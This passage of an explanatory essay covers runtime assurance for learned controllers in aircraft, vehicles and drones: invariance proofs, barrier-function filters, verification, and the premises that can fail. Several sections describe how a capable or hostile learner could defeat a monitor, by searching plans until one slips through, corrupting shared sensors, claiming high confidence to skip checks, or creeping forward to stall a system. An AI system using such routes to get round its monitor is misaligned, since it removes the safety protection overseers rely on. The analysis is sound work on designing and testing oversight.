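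*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues from the working group that revised the standard, explains how to decide where the learner may operate. At every operating point, designers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they must build it or forbid the learner to operate there. They must also develop the trusted parts to the level of assurance that the learner's task would have required, so if the learner's failure could destroy the aircraft, the monitor must meet the strictest level.

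This moves the burden of proof to simpler components and allows systems that the cautious view would exclude. One of the standard's examples, from a software specialist at the FAA, is an autopilot that continues to learn in flight. A recovery function backs it up, and if that fails too, the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. The working group also wanted developers to be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the certification. The same monitor might therefore supervise several generations of increasingly capable learners.

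### The invariance theorem

Let $x$ be the state of the system, such as its position, speed and attitude, $u$ the command that reaches the actuators, and $d$ everything the equations leave out, such as gusts. The designers' model is

$$\dot x = f(x,u,d), \qquad u \in U, \quad d \in D$$

$U$ contains every command the actuators can carry out. The disturbance bound, $D$, is the largest effect the designers assume unmodelled forces can have. $E$ is the safety envelope.

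A system can be inside its envelope and still be doomed, like the aircraft that was sinking too fast to pull up. The monitor therefore has to protect a smaller set of states, the recoverable set $R$. A state belongs to $R$ if the backup controller, starting from there, can keep the system inside $E$ for ever, whatever disturbance within the bound occurs:

$$R = \{x : \phi_b(t;x,d) \in E \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ and every } d \text{ within } D\}$$

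Here $\phi_b(t;x,d)$ is the state after $t$ seconds under the backup controller.

Once the backup controller takes over in $R$, the system stays in $R$. Suppose that after three seconds it reached a state from which some permitted gust could push it out of the envelope. Then the disturbance during those three seconds, followed by that gust, would be a permitted disturbance that pushes the system out of the envelope from its original state, even with the backup controller running. No such disturbance exists, because the original state was in $R$.

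The monitor checks the system every $T$ seconds. It leaves the learner in control until the next check only if, for every command in $U$ and every disturbance in $D$, the system would stay inside $E$ in the meantime and end up in $R$. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over until the next check.

The theorem is that a system that starts in $R$ never leaves $E$, whatever the learner commands. To prove it, take any check at which the system is in $R$. If the monitor leaves the learner in control, the test guarantees that the system stays in $E$ and is back in $R$ at the next check. If the backup controller takes over, the system stays in $R$, which lies inside $E$. Either way, the system is in $R$ at the next check, and the same argument applies again.

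The proof holds for any source of commands, including a random number generator or an adversary who has studied the monitor's code and knows every gust for the next hour. The adversary can pair each gust with the worst command, but the test has already covered every combination of command and disturbance. The monitor does not have to predict what the learner will do, so it need not be as good at prediction as the learner.

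Planning further ahead does not help the learner either. In the narrowing valley example, each check showed only that the next ten seconds were safe. The theorem instead requires every interval to end in a state from which the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, so the monitor would intervene while the aircraft still had room to turn.

The theorem covers the learner that shifts fuel towards the tail only if the designers include the fuel pump among the commands $u$ and the aircraft's balance in the state $x$, because "every possible command" means every command in the model.

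In practice, designers often use a less cautious test. They allow the command the learner actually requested if keeping it constant until the next check would leave the system in $R$. The proof is the same, but the monitor intervenes less often.

Designers rarely know $R$ exactly. Hobbs and colleagues note that the usual ways of calculating such sets scale badly to complicated systems and may greatly underestimate the largest safe set. An underestimate is still usable if the backup controller also keeps the system inside that smaller set, but it reduces performance because the monitor intervenes earlier than necessary.

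### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle is moving at 20 m/s towards a wall on a dry road. It can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and its backup controller brakes at 6 m/s². Both figures include the effect of the worst slope and wind within the disturbance bound. The envelope contains every state in which the vehicle has not reached the wall, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds.

Braking from speed $v$ takes $v^2/(2 \times 6)$ metres, so the vehicle is recoverable if its distance from the wall is at least $v^2/12$. At 20 m/s that is 33.3 metres. The trigger distance has to be longer than this, because the learner could accelerate as hard as possible between checks. If the vehicle passed a check at 33.4 metres, it could be 31.4 metres from the wall at 20.3 m/s by the next one, and would need 34.3 metres to stop. Even with full braking from there, it would hit the wall at about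 6 m/s.

The monitor has to allow for the worst command before the next check. With acceleration $a$ and braking $b$, the minimum distance at which it can leave the learner in control is

$$s_{\min} = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

With these numbers, the vehicle covers 2.0 metres at its current speed, 0.015 metres more from the acceleration and 34.34 metres while braking, or about 36.4 metres in total. If the learner is still in control 36.4 metres from the wall and accelerates fully, the next check triggers the brakes and the vehicle stops about four centimetres from the wall.

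In the formula, the trigger distance depends on how fast the vehicle can accelerate, how hard it can brake and how often the monitor checks, but not on the learner's intelligence. Doubling the acceleration to 6 m/s² adds only about a metre to that distance. Checking once a second adds 29 metres, so a slow monitor is a much bigger problem here than high acceleration.

A hostile learner can still keep the vehicle from doing anything useful, even though it can never make the vehicle touch the wall. If the switch hands back control after the vehicle stops, the learner can creep forward until the monitor stops it again. Designers who want a five-metre gap have to write that into the envelope. They can also use what Hobbs and colleagues call a latched design, in which the backup controller keeps control until the system meets a separate release condition, such as approval by a human operator.

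The envelope also restricts a benign learner. The learner may have learned to steer round the wall from 25 metres, but this monitor's model has no steering, so the vehicle brakes at 36.4 metres anyway. Nobody is hurt, but the learner's extra knowledge goes unused, which defenders of runtime assurance accept.

### Correcting a command with a barrier function

Switching to full braking is abrupt. A safety filter instead alters the learner's command as little as possible. The most common kind relies on a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits a command only if

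$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u,d) \ge -\alpha(h(x)) \quad \text{for every } d \in D$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero at the edge. Far inside the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks as the system nears the edge and reaches zero there. If $\alpha(h) = ch$ for some positive constant $c$, then $h$ cannot decay faster than $e^{-ct}$, so it never becomes negative.

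Among the permitted commands, the filter chooses the one closest to the learner's request, $u_{\text{des}}$:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition above}$$

For many vehicles the condition is linear in $u$, and a computer can solve the problem quickly enough for every control update. The hard part is finding an $h$ for which some permitted command always exists. Otherwise, the vehicle may reach a state where the filter has no safe command to send.

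For the vehicle and the wall, a suitable function is $h = s - v^2/12$, the distance left over after full braking. If the command $u$ is the acceleration, the condition becomes

$$u \le -6 + \frac{6ch}{v}$$

With $c = 1$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter leaves every command unchanged until the vehicle is about 63 metres from the wall. If the vehicle is still travelling at 20 m/s at 50 metres, the filter makes it brake at 1 m/s² or harder, and at 40 metres the minimum is 4 m/s². Full braking is always available, so a permitted command always exists. A larger $c$ makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. The condition has to hold at every instant, so designers need extra margin if the filter updates only every 0.1 seconds.

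Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology that depends on this method. Researchers elsewhere upload code that drives small robots around a shared arena. The operators could not realistically verify every program, so they treat each one as a black box and use a barrier-function filter to stop the robots colliding. This is close to the situation the theorem describes, because the filter's designers have never seen the controllers. But the robots are simple to model, and their users have no particular reason to attack the filter.

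Aircraft are a harder case. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) presents a barrier-function system developed for the VISTA F-16, a jet used to test flight control software. The system smoothly blends commands from a pilot or AI agent with safe ones, so the aircraft can operate at the edge of its envelope without crossing it.

Enforcing the limit can make the aircraft less robust in other ways. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) examines a flight controller with a gain margin of about 2.5 (8.1 decibels) and a phase margin (the additional lag it can tolerate) of about 47 degrees. The controller broke its pitch-rate limit without a filter. A standard barrier-function filter kept it within the limit, but both margins vanished whenever the filter was active.

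The result is consistent with the theorem, because the aircraft stayed within its limits. But engineers normally keep those margins to protect against errors in their model. A filter that uses them up makes the guarantee depend more heavily on that model just when the guarantee is needed.

### Keeping an escape plan ready

Barrier functions and recoverable sets are difficult to calculate in advance for a complicated vehicle. A predictive filter does more of the calculation during operation. Designers need only a small set of states that they know to be safe indefinitely, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling at a safe height. Before accepting a command, the filter simulates the vehicle carrying it out for one time step and then following an escape plan. It accepts the command if the whole path stays inside the envelope and ends in the safe set.

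The guarantee follows by the same kind of step-by-step argument. The system starts with a valid escape plan. Each command the filter accepts leaves another valid plan for the next step. If the filter can't find a new plan, it carries out the rest of the old one, which still leads to safety.

The plan for the vehicle at 20 m/s is to brake until it stops. At 38 metres, the filter accepts full acceleration for the next 0.1 seconds because the vehicle could still stop afterwards. At 36 metres, full acceleration would not leave room to stop, but an acceleration of just under 2 m/s² would. A filter that looks for the closest acceptable command would allow that lower acceleration, whereas the switching monitor would already be braking at 6 m/s².

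Even the planner can be unverified. Hobbs and colleagues note that a neural network could propose the escape plans, since the filter checks each one and keeps the last one that passed. Engineers could therefore use learning to enlarge the safe region without trusting the learned component. The filter still has to predict the recovery correctly, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that this prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the plan gets longer.

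Checking a single simulated path is not enough when there are disturbances, because a gust could push the vehicle off it. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that calculates boxes containing every state the system could reach under any disturbance within the bound. At each update, the algorithm calculates these boxes first for the requested command, then for the backup controller taking over afterwards. It passes the command on only if every state in the boxes is safe and the last box lies entirely inside a safe set verified beforehand. Otherwise, it applies the backup command.

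The algorithm was tested on a spacecraft simulator at the Georgia Institute of Technology that had to keep its line of sight within a fixed angle. A person with a joystick gave commands that could be unsafe, and the algorithm overrode them when necessary. The safety calculation took about a millisecond, which was fast enough for a controller that updated about ten times a second. The experiment adds little evidence about capable learners because a person with a joystick tries only a few of the possible commands, and the mathematical argument has to cover the rest.

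### NASA Langley's machine-checked proof

Even a short argument can contain a mistake, especially when it combines continuous motion with a monitor that checks only at intervals. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, report work at NASA's Langley Research Center that reduces this risk. They described Simplex in a formal language for such mixed systems and proved it safe in PVS, a program that checks each step of a proof. The general proof treats the untrusted controller as a black box.

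The result is a rule that designers can apply to their own aircraft. They choose a handover condition, which plays the part of the recoverable set, and then have to prove three things:

- At the start, the system is safe, and it satisfies either the monitor's condition or the handover condition.
- If the untrusted controller runs from a safe state, with no gap between checks longer than the sampling interval, the system remains safe. It also still satisfies one of those two conditions.
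- From any state that satisfies the handover condition, the backup controller keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

A second version of the rule covers systems that hand control back to the untrusted controller after a recovery.

The researchers applied the rules to three drone scenarios. In one, a fixed-wing drone has to stay inside a circular airspace. An untrusted controller flies it in an inner circle surrounded by a warning band. When the drone enters the band, the backup controller turns it anticlockwise until it faces the centre, then flies it straight back. The band has to be at least as wide as the distance the drone may cover before the next check plus the diameter of its turn.

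For example, a drone that flies at up to 50 m/s might be checked every 0.1 seconds and turn at a quarter of a radian per second. It could travel 5 metres before the monitor detected that it had left the inner circle, and its turn would have a radius of 200 metres. The warning band would then have to be 405 metres wide. This width doesn't depend on how clever the untrusted controller is, though it would increase if the drone had a higher top speed.

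In a scenario where one drone follows another, the researchers could prove safety only after adding an upper limit on the time between checks. Without the proof, designers might have missed their assumption that the monitor is fast enough. This is a good reason to use a proof checker, which rejects a proof that depends on an unstated assumption.

The examples are less general than the phrase "black box" suggests. The researchers assume that the untrusted controller cannot exceed a certain speed, and in the scenario where one drone follows another, they also assume limits on the leader's speed. In the airspace example, they ignore height. They also leave aside the practical difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in an industrial system. They have established that the logic of Simplex is sound and that the safety of these three designs follows from the stated assumptions.

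### Arguing the case to an airworthiness authority

In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) asked whether this reasoning could satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria, which assume that reviewers can verify the controller directly. An earlier study had shown how a switching design could meet the criteria with a simple adaptive controller. Rowanhill and colleagues considered a neural network that might keep learning in operation, with a filter based on barrier functions constraining its outputs.

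They reviewed the criteria relevant to autonomous control in sections 14 and 15 of the handbook and found two that such a network could not easily meet by the usual methods. One requires developers to evaluate whether the software contributes to hazards, and the other requires a plan for verifying all the functions of the integrated system. For both, they built a structured argument that the filter keeps the vehicle within its safety constraints even when the network issues an unsafe command.

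They found no limitation for the second criterion. The argument only partly satisfies the first, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. If nobody wrote a constraint against a hazard, the filter gives no reason to think the network will avoid it.

For the argument, developers have to supply 51 pieces of evidence, including mathematical proofs, simulations, analyses of the vehicle's dynamics, measurements of delays, and expert reviews. This is a lot of work for two criteria, though developers could reuse much of it when they replace the network. The researchers did not have time to analyse other important sections of the handbook, including those on systems and control behaviour. Their study shows how a developer could make the case, but no authority has used it to approve an aircraft.

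Hobbs and colleagues are also more careful in their practical advice than in their statement of the guarantee. They describe runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, but say that some confidence in the learner itself is still needed. They advise against it where a simple controller would do, because the extra components add cost and can fail or be attacked.

### What the theorem assumes

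The theorem itself is hardly in dispute. The disagreement is over its premises, and over whether a more capable learner makes some of them less likely to hold. Sha lists three for any design of this kind: the learner cannot corrupt the trusted parts, those parts run on time, and the simple controller works despite the faults that designers have allowed for. The full list is longer:

1. The system is in the recoverable set when the learner first takes control. If the vehicle starts 20 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, no monitor can save it.
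2. The envelope excludes every harm that matters. The vehicle's envelope excludes hitting the wall, but it would permit hitting a pedestrian in front of it.
3. The learner can affect the system only through commands that the switch can block. It has no other actuator, and it cannot alter the monitor, the switch or the backup controller.
4. The monitor knows the state of the system, or knows it to within an error that the designers have included in the trigger threshold. If the distance sensor can be wrong by a metre, the vehicle has to start braking at 37.4 metres.
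5. The checks and the handover happen on time. The 36.4 metres allow for 0.1 seconds between checks and for brakes that respond at once.
6. The backup controller and its actuators work when the monitor calls on them, even after any fault that the designers have said the system must survive.
7. The designers have calculated the recoverable set correctly, or have chosen a smaller set in which the backup controller can also keep the system. The software does what the mathematics requires.
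8. The equations describe how the real system responds to commands, and everything they leave out stays within the disturbance bound. For the vehicle, this means that the brakes really do deliver at least 6 m/s². In the method of Rowanhill and colleagues, the evidence for such a bound is a table of limits, a review of standards and literature, and the judgement of experts.

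## The case that an envelope is only as good as its designers' model

Sceptics of fixed envelopes accept the invariance theorem but dispute its premises, which are claims the designers made about brakes, sensors, weather or harm before the system entered service. A proof checker can confirm that safety follows from those claims, but not that they are true. Hobbs and colleagues concede that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the deviation is significant.

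Errors in the designers' model are more than an ordinary engineering problem when the learner can predict the system's behavior better than the designers can. A learner that has driven the same road ten thousand times, for example, may estimate the road's grip better than the people who built the monitor. The monitor then permits some commands that the learner could predict will end in a crash. Whether the learner avoids those commands depends on its objective, and the envelope was supposed to keep the system safe regardless of that objective.

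### A wet road

The monitor for the vehicle approaching the wall assumes that the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s². Suppose the last stretch of road is wet, so that the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², and no sensor reports the water to the monitor. In the theorem's terms, the water costs 2 m/s² of braking that the disturbance bound did not allow for. At 20 m/s, with the same acceleration and the same 0.1 seconds between checks, the monitor should now act at

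$$20 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 0.1^2 + \frac{20.3^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 53.5 \text{ metres}$$

It still acts at 36.4 metres. In the worst case, the vehicle just passes a check at that distance, accelerates for another tenth of a second and starts braking 34.3 metres from the wall at 20.3 m/s. It then hits the wall at

$$\sqrt{20.3^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 34.3} \approx 11.7 \text{ m/s}$$

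which is about 42 km/h. Every component has worked as specified. A vehicle still moving at 20 m/s can no longer stop once it is within 50 metres of the wall, but the monitor leaves the learner in control for almost 14 metres more. When the brakes come on, the monitor could measure how poorly the vehicle is slowing, but by then the backup controller has nothing better to try.

A learner that noticed the poor grip at the previous bend could slow down in time. The system would then be safe because of the learner, but the theorem was meant to guarantee safety with any learner.

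Pilots have had the same problem on runways. *Accounting for the Progressive Decrease in Runway Friction* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews 11 landings between 2008 and 2022 in which aircraft overran wet runways. In ten of them, the tyres achieved less braking friction than the FAA's wet-runway formula predicts. The formula uses ground speed and tyre pressure but omits water depth, surface texture, rubber deposits, tyre wear and temperature. Airports generally don't measure water depth, and none of the crews had information that would have led them to assume conditions worse than an ordinary wet runway.

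These cases show that an official braking model can be too optimistic for the conditions in which people rely on it most. They don't show how often the formula fails, because the NTSB examined overruns, not landings in general. Operational errors, such as touching down too far along the runway, also contributed to all 11 cases.

Road vehicles have even more ways to lose grip. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars. The RSS formula for following distance gives the trigger distance above if the car in front is stationary. The guarantee can fail if a road suddenly ices over, a lorry spills its cargo or a puddle splashes the brake discs. Even an accurate figure for the road's average grip isn't enough, because braking depends on the surface under each tyre. The car in front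 may brake on a cleared track in the snow while the one behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

The disturbances also depend on where the learner takes the vehicle. If engineers set a drone's gust bound from the strongest gust in a thousand hours of ordinary flying, that bound reflects the routes earlier controllers flew. A new learner that saves energy by flying close to buildings will encounter different wind conditions.

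### Actuators and the backup controller

An error in the vehicle's maximum acceleration does little harm, because the trigger distance barely depends on it. Leaving out an actuator is more serious. The designers' model has no steering, but tyres share their grip between turning and braking. If the tyres can supply 6 m/s² in total and a bend uses 4 m/s², about 4.5 m/s² is left for braking ($\sqrt{6^2 - 4^2}$). A learner that steers through this bend on a dry road therefore loses almost as much braking as the water took away.

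The backup controller also takes over a vehicle in whatever condition the learner has left it. Koopman and colleagues list overheated brakes and worn tyres among the causes of weak braking. A learner that brakes late and hard at every junction to save time may break no rule, but its brakes will be hot when the monitor intervenes. Designers can deal with this by adding brake temperature to the state the monitor tracks. Hobbs and colleagues do the same with fuel in a spacecraft example, where the envelope forbids running out. This works only for quantities the designers thought to include.

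Sometimes the backup controller is too weak. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, studies learned controllers for mobile phone networks, where load that one cell sheds moves to its neighbours. He requires the backup controller to have more authority than the learner, because otherwise it can't undo what the learner did. He adds that applied runtime assurance often wrongly treats every safe state as recoverable, which makes the monitor act too late.

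### States that look the same

The theorem assumes that the monitor knows the system's state to within a stated error. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft landing at an airport with vehicles on the ground. The paper notes that the monitor has only the vehicles' perceived positions, so even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk of a collision.

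Designers may underestimate how quickly the chance of at least one error grows with the number of measurements. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 13 quantities, each with a 95% chance of lying within its own error range. If the errors are independent, all 13 lie within their ranges at once only 51% of the time, so a monitor that treats the combined ranges as 95% reliable will have at least one quantity outside its range about half the time.

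They also prove a limit on what any monitor can do when two states produce similar measurements. Suppose the vehicle is 51 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. On a dry road, it can safely hold its speed until the next check. On the wet road, it has to brake now, because it needs 50 metres to stop. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the monitor permits the vehicle to hold its speed on the wet road, and $\beta$ the probability that it refuses on the dry one. Let $\delta$ measure how well the monitor's data distinguish the two roads, from 0 if the data are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

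$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

The probability of any decision based on the data can differ between the two roads by at most $\delta$. If the monitor's sensors can't distinguish the roads ($\delta = 0$) and the monitor permits the command 99% of the time on dry roads, it also permits it 99% of the time on wet ones. With $\delta = 0.2$, it still permits the command at least 79% of the time on wet roads, and better software can't lower that minimum. A learner with a camera may be able to tell the roads apart because it has data that the monitor lacks.

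Wan and colleagues leave designers two options: rule out wet roads before the vehicle sets off, or permit only commands that are safe on both wet and dry roads. The monitor can also accept the learner's warning that the road is wet, since this only removes permitted commands, but it can't safely accept the learner's assurance that the road is dry. A rule that skips the check whenever the learner reports high confidence lets the learner bypass the monitor.

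### Sensors that the learner and monitor share

A monitor adds less protection if it depends on the same sensor as the learner. Suppose the shared distance sensor reads 10 metres too far. Nothing prompts the learner to brake early, and the monitor acts when the true distance is only 26.4 metres. On a dry road with perfect brakes, the vehicle can then hit the wall at about 11 m/s.

A shared cause of failure can make a learner and its monitor fail together much more often. Suppose the learner makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000 and the monitor fails on one trip in 1,000. If these failures are independent, they coincide on one trip in a million. If a faulty sensor causes both on one trip in 10,000, they coincide about a hundred times as often.

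Separate sensors don't remove the problem if both components learned to interpret them from the same data. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model that chooses actions and a model that evaluates them can fail together if they share data and internal representations. If neither model's training data includes a grey lorry against a grey sky, both may miss the lorry, so the second model adds little protection.

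Engineers do plan for bad sensors. Hobbs and colleagues discuss Auto GCAS, an F-16 system that automatically pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. A failed navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system must not intervene when a subsystem it relies on has failed. This stops the monitor from causing a crash but leaves the aircraft without its protection. An F-16 still has a pilot in that case, but a learning system that relies on the same failed unit would be a poor substitute for one.

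A monitor with enough sensors can use the others to correct for a faulty one. Al-Eryani proves when this is possible for a monitor that intervenes only once the system has left a trigger region, given an attacker who can set some of the measurements to any value. The monitor can make the right decision only if enough uncorrupted measurements remain to determine which side of the safety boundary the system is on. It doesn't need to determine the rest of the state.

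For example, three sensors measuring the distance to the wall can tolerate one corrupt reading, because the other two agree. With only two sensors, if one reads 30 metres and the other 60, there is no way to tell which is corrupt. Acting on the shorter reading keeps the vehicle safe but lets the attacker stop it at will. Acting on the longer one risks a crash. More computing power doesn't help, because a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same readings. The positive half of the result assumes noiseless measurements and a correct model of the system, so real monitors also need some margin.

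An ordinary learner can't write false values into its monitor's sensors. One that processes camera images for both itself and the monitor could.

### Harms that nobody listed

An envelope excludes only the states its designers wrote down. Hobbs and colleagues say that in practice designers can rarely define the entire set of constraints explicitly. Other subsystems, human operators and faults all add conditions, and the monitor's interventions can also do harm. Auto GCAS, for example, must not pull up while the aircraft is refuelling in the air.

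A self-driving vehicle can keep a safe distance from everything around it and still skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted zone. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a planner with faults of this kind. Without runtime assurance, the vehicle succeeded in 44% of its missions. A monitor that also predicted the course of the mission consistently outperformed monitors that checked only driving safety. But that monitor could keep the vehicle out of the restricted zone only because someone had specified where the zone was.

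Gaps in the list of harms matter more as a system becomes more capable. A weak planner that can find only one route to its destination may never encounter an unlisted harm. A better planner compares thousands of routes, and if the fastest crosses a school playground that nobody marked as forbidden, its objective may favour that route.

### Searching for a plan that passes

Most of these errors would endanger a system under any controller, including a human pilot. A more capable learner can change how often the system ends up in situations where the monitor is wrong, even though it doesn't change physical conditions such as how wet the road is. The simplest way it can do this is by searching.

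The invariance theorem gives a worst-case bound, which covers every command and every disturbance in the model. Many monitors come with a statistical bound instead. Engineers might run a monitor on a large number of unsafe plans and find that it lets through 1 in 10,000. That figure describes plans that arrive one at a time from a particular source. Now suppose a planner proposes an unsafe plan, the monitor rejects it, and the planner tries another until one passes. If the monitor's error rate on each plan is $\alpha$ and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ unsafe plans passes is

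$$1 - (1-\alpha)^k$$

With $\alpha$ = 1 in 10,000 and $k$ = 10,000, this is 63%. The monitor is no worse than before, and the planner needs no information about it. As Wan and colleagues stress, retrying is enough even without hostile intent, and planners routinely retry or choose the best of several candidates.

The 63% figure assumes that the monitor's mistakes on different plans are independent. If the monitor makes the same mistake on all the plans or on none, the risk stays at 1 in 10,000 however many the planner tries. If no two mistakes can occur together, 10,000 plans are certain to include one that passes. An engineer who knows only the error rate for single plans therefore can't work out what the rate will be once a planner starts searching.

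Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a monitor's estimates of stopping distance are right on average, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Among 10,000 independent estimates, the most optimistic will typically be almost 4 metres too short. A planner that prefers late braking will tend to pick plans whose stopping distances the monitor underestimates.

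A certificate can limit a statistical bound to certain conditions. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certified failure rates for AI systems and a monitor that triggers a minimum-risk manoeuvre when conditions leave the certified range, for instance in extreme weather. This would help in an unusual storm, but not if a new planner began to search through more options while the weather stayed the same.

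At each check, a monitor in effect defines a set of permitted commands. Wan and colleagues show that engineers have to measure the probability that this set contains at least one unsafe command, because it equals the highest probability with which any learner could get an unsafe command through. If engineers can bound that probability, the bound still holds when they replace the learner with a better one, or even with an adversary. This requires that the learner can reach the actuators only through the monitor and that the backup controller works.

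Simplex and barrier-function filters already meet this condition if the monitor knows the full state and the designers' model is correct. The theorem therefore holds against search, but search defeats monitors whose guarantee is only an average, and it can defeat a worst-case monitor whose "worst case" is only the worst that engineers have seen so far. Koopman and colleagues write that adopting a worst case that is only probably true "simply buries the problem".

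### Requisite variety and the good regulator theorem

Two theorems from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things, seem to give sceptics a more general argument. They appear to show that a regulator must match, or contain a model of, whatever it regulates. If so, a simple monitor could never control a learner more complex than itself.

The first is the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby published in the 1950s. Suppose any of six disturbances can strike a system, and the regulator has two possible responses. Suppose also that, for a given response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. Then the regulator can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below three. With $N_D$ disturbances and $N_R$ responses, the number of outcomes $N_Z$ satisfies

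$$N_Z \ge \frac{N_D}{N_R}$$

so the regulator needs six responses to produce the same outcome every time.

Even if each of a learner's million possible commands counts as a disturbance, the monitor doesn't need a vast repertoire of responses. The law applies when different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. Once a switch disconnects the learner, none of its commands has any effect, and the vehicle brakes. An envelope also allows more than one outcome, since the vehicle can stop anywhere short of the wall.

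The law does restrict how a backup controller can respond to disturbances that the switch can't block. A backup controller that can only brake, for example, has no useful response to a lorry coming up too fast from behind.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved the second result. They call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how widely the outcomes are scattered:

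$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$$

The theorem says that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its response as a function of the state of the system. To prove it, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes picks a response that leads to outcome $z_1$, and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome, $z_2$. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less scattered, so the regulator wasn't optimal. So in any given state, all the responses an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. The simplest such regulator uses only one response for each state.

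Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only that function from states to responses. The vehicle's monitor already has one, because it maps distance and speed to braking or not braking. The theorem doesn't require the monitor to predict anything, let alone simulate the learner. Counting the learner's commands as part of the system changes little, because the function can give the same response to all of them. The theorem even allows for regulators that aren't models but work equally well, though these are more complicated than necessary.

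Low entropy is also a poor measure of safety. A vehicle that hits the wall at the same speed every time has outcomes with zero entropy. Conant and Ashby also describe the criterion an envelope uses, that every outcome should fall within a set of good ones, but their theorem is about entropy. Sceptics therefore do better to rely on the wet-road example than on either theorem. The monitor needs accurate figures for the brakes, the sensors and the road, but it doesn't need a model of how the learner chooses its actions.

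### Margins from physical limits

Defenders of runtime assurance reply that designers can take those figures from physical limits that no learner can change. A motor has a maximum torque, and a battery holds a limited amount of energy. A learner that predicts its surroundings very well still can't make the vehicle accelerate harder than the motor allows. If the designers' figure of 3 m/s² comes from the motor's limits rather than from recordings of how earlier controllers drove, a more capable learner doesn't make it less reliable.

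The same applies to a sensor with a known maximum error. Wan and colleagues point out that bounds derived from such hard limits hold no matter how the learner chooses its actions. A statistical bound can also remain valid when the learner changes, if it depends only on outside noise. But a bound that engineers calibrated on recordings of one learner may not hold for another.

This is a good answer where the premise is an upper limit on what the learner can do, such as maximum power or top speed. But the guarantee also depends on lower limits, such as the minimum braking available to the backup controller, and physics provides few of those. Friction on ice can be close to zero. Even upper limits may depend on equipment. A safe following distance depends on how hard the car in front can brake, and Koopman and colleagues note that friction coefficients can exceed 1 for some materials, so a rigorous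 proof requires restrictions on which tyres people fit.

Designers can choose a very pessimistic floor, but this makes the system less useful. Koopman and colleagues calculate following distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second. If the car in front can brake at up to 1 g and the one behind can brake at 0.6 g or more, 40.5 metres is enough. If the car behind may be on ice and can count on only 0.05 g, it needs 695 metres. A monitor with one fixed floor for all weather would have to enforce 695 metres even on dry roads.

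Lowering the speed is often a better way to add margin. At 20 km/h, the vehicle approaching the wall would need about 35.5 metres to stop even if it could brake at only 0.05 g, so the original trigger distance of 36.4 metres would be enough. The designers would need to know nothing about the learner and very little about the surface, but they would still need to know that the road was level. On a downhill slope of more than about 5%, the pull of gravity along the road would exceed the available friction, and the vehicle wouldn't stop.

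*VLM-CASE* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, argues that braking and friction vary so much that any settings chosen in advance will be either dangerous or too cautious on real roads. This is too pessimistic for a slow vehicle on a flat, private site, where a margin that covers ice may cause only a few minutes' delay a day. But it holds for a car on a motorway, where no single braking figure is both safe in winter and tolerable in summer.

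## The case for revising the envelope as knowledge grows

Designers need one braking figure for winter and summer only if nobody may change it later. Some engineers therefore keep the envelope but adjust it as new measurements come in, tightening the limit where the designers were too optimistic and loosening it where they were too cautious. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, object that a model chosen in advance restricts what a learner can explore and "at worst may fail to keep the real system safe".

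### The Hudson River ditching

A fixed limit can also hinder someone who understands the situation better than the limit's designers did. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet, shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust, and the captain ditched in the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out.

On the A320, computers translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal mode, they prevent a stall by limiting the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Once that angle passes a threshold, the stick position sets it directly, and the pilot cannot exceed the maximum even by pulling the stick fully back.

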